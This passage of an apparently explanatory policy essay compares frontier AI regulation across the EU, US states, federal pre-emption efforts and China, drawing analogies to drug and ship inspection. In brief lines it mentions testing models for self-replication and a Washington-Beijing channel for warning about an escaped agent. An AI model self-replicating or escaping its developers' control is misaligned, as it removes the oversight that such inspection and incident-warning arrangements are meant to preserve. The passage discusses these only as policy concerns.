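Enforcement is harder when the company has no local office. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it handled Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing the data. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model weights.

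AI also differs from shipping in how much a foreign regulator can inspect. A port inspector can walk around the whole ship, but a European who uses an American model receives only its answers. The training runs, the test environments and the monitoring of agents stay in America, where the Hugging Face attack began. If a company uses a model only internally, not even the answers reach Europe, so regulators there have nothing to inspect.

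Drug regulators have dealt with the first of these problems. The FDA inspects foreign factories that make medicines for Americans, and can block a factory's products if the owner refuses an inspection. In 2008 it blocked more than 30 generic medicines from two Indian plants owned by the drugmaker Ranbaxy because of faults in how the plants were run. The Commission could follow the FDA's example if it had the power to inspect developers' test environments abroad and to bar developers that refused from the European market. That penalty would not affect a developer that sells nothing in Europe.

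Only the second and third kinds of duty can apply to purely internal work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from a Washington think tank, notes that the California bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have put duties on providers of computing power as well as on developers. A single state's duties on these providers would have limited effect, since many of the largest data centres are in other states. The federal government could do more, because it controls the whole territory and the export of chips.

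### Fifty states and one Congress

The pork ruling also suggests the companies' best argument against state laws, which is that a developer could face fifty sets of conditions if every state may set its own for selling a model. Port inspectors avoid this problem by enforcing the same international rules everywhere. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Washington state wrote its own rules for oil tankers on subjects such as crew training and navigation watches. The Supreme Court struck down several of them in 2000 because federal law already governed those subjects.

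One framework will largely satisfy the three existing state laws on frontier AI, so companies have more reason to worry about future laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, most of them on subjects other than frontier models. CCIA estimates that federal pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state ones, would save the government $600 billion through 2035, but this figure rests on the group's own assumptions about AI adoption.

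Proposals for pre-emption have become narrower. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The next attempt, in June 2026, was a bipartisan draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objects that three years "is a lifetime in AI". If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 500-fold in that time.

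The administration has also put pressure on states directly, and two gave way without any developer threatening to leave. Fiefia's own bill would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans. It passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after a letter from the White House, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In Colorado, the Justice Department and xAI sued over the state's AI law, and legislators replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled, Broadband Breakfast reported.

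Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would let stricter state laws stand, as workplace safety law already does. A state can run its own workplace safety programme if OSHA finds it at least as effective as the federal one, which is how California came to have stricter rules for refineries. The bill would have to give someone the job of deciding which AI laws are stricter, as OSHA does for workplaces. That would be hard if, for example, the federal law required an annual audit and a state required quarterly public reports but no audit.

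### Chinese developers

A developer that moved to China would still face official review. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public must register models that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before release. No American law requires this kind of permission. But the assessment is mostly about content, such as whether the model upholds "core socialist values", and Zhang and colleagues find that the rules do little about catastrophic risk.

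China's frontier frameworks are voluntary. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, published one for other developers to copy. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for more protection and oversight. Its "red lines" mark unacceptable risks, such as making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, and crossing one can lead to limits on development or release. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had signed broader safety commitments in December 2024. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication but has not published the results. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make frameworks compulsory.

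American state laws may not reach some of these companies even when Americans use their models. Z.ai, which publishes GLM-5.3, had revenue of about $44 million in 2024. Unless its revenue has since grown more than elevenfold, California would not require it to write a framework, however much computation it used. The EU has no revenue test, so its law would apply to Z.ai once one of the company's models on the European market counted as posing systemic risk.

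### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Neither the United States nor China can inspect the other's laboratories, and a shared code like the one for shipping would need both to agree. In September 2026 they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its aims include sharing good practice in testing advanced models and having a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

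The results so far are modest. After Trump met Xi Jinping in China in November, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. On the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which makes a treaty on frontier models unlikely while he is in office.

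Port-state control began in 1982 with an agreement short of a treaty. Fourteen countries agreed to coordinate inspections that each could already make under its own powers, and the ISM Code came more than a decade later. Governments that control large markets could start the same way with AI, by agreeing on what to ask of any developer that sells there and sharing what they find. Political disputes would still get in the way, as they did in shipping when the Paris members suspended Russia in May 2022. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing would need less agreement, since each side could warn the other about an escaped agent without accepting the other's rules.
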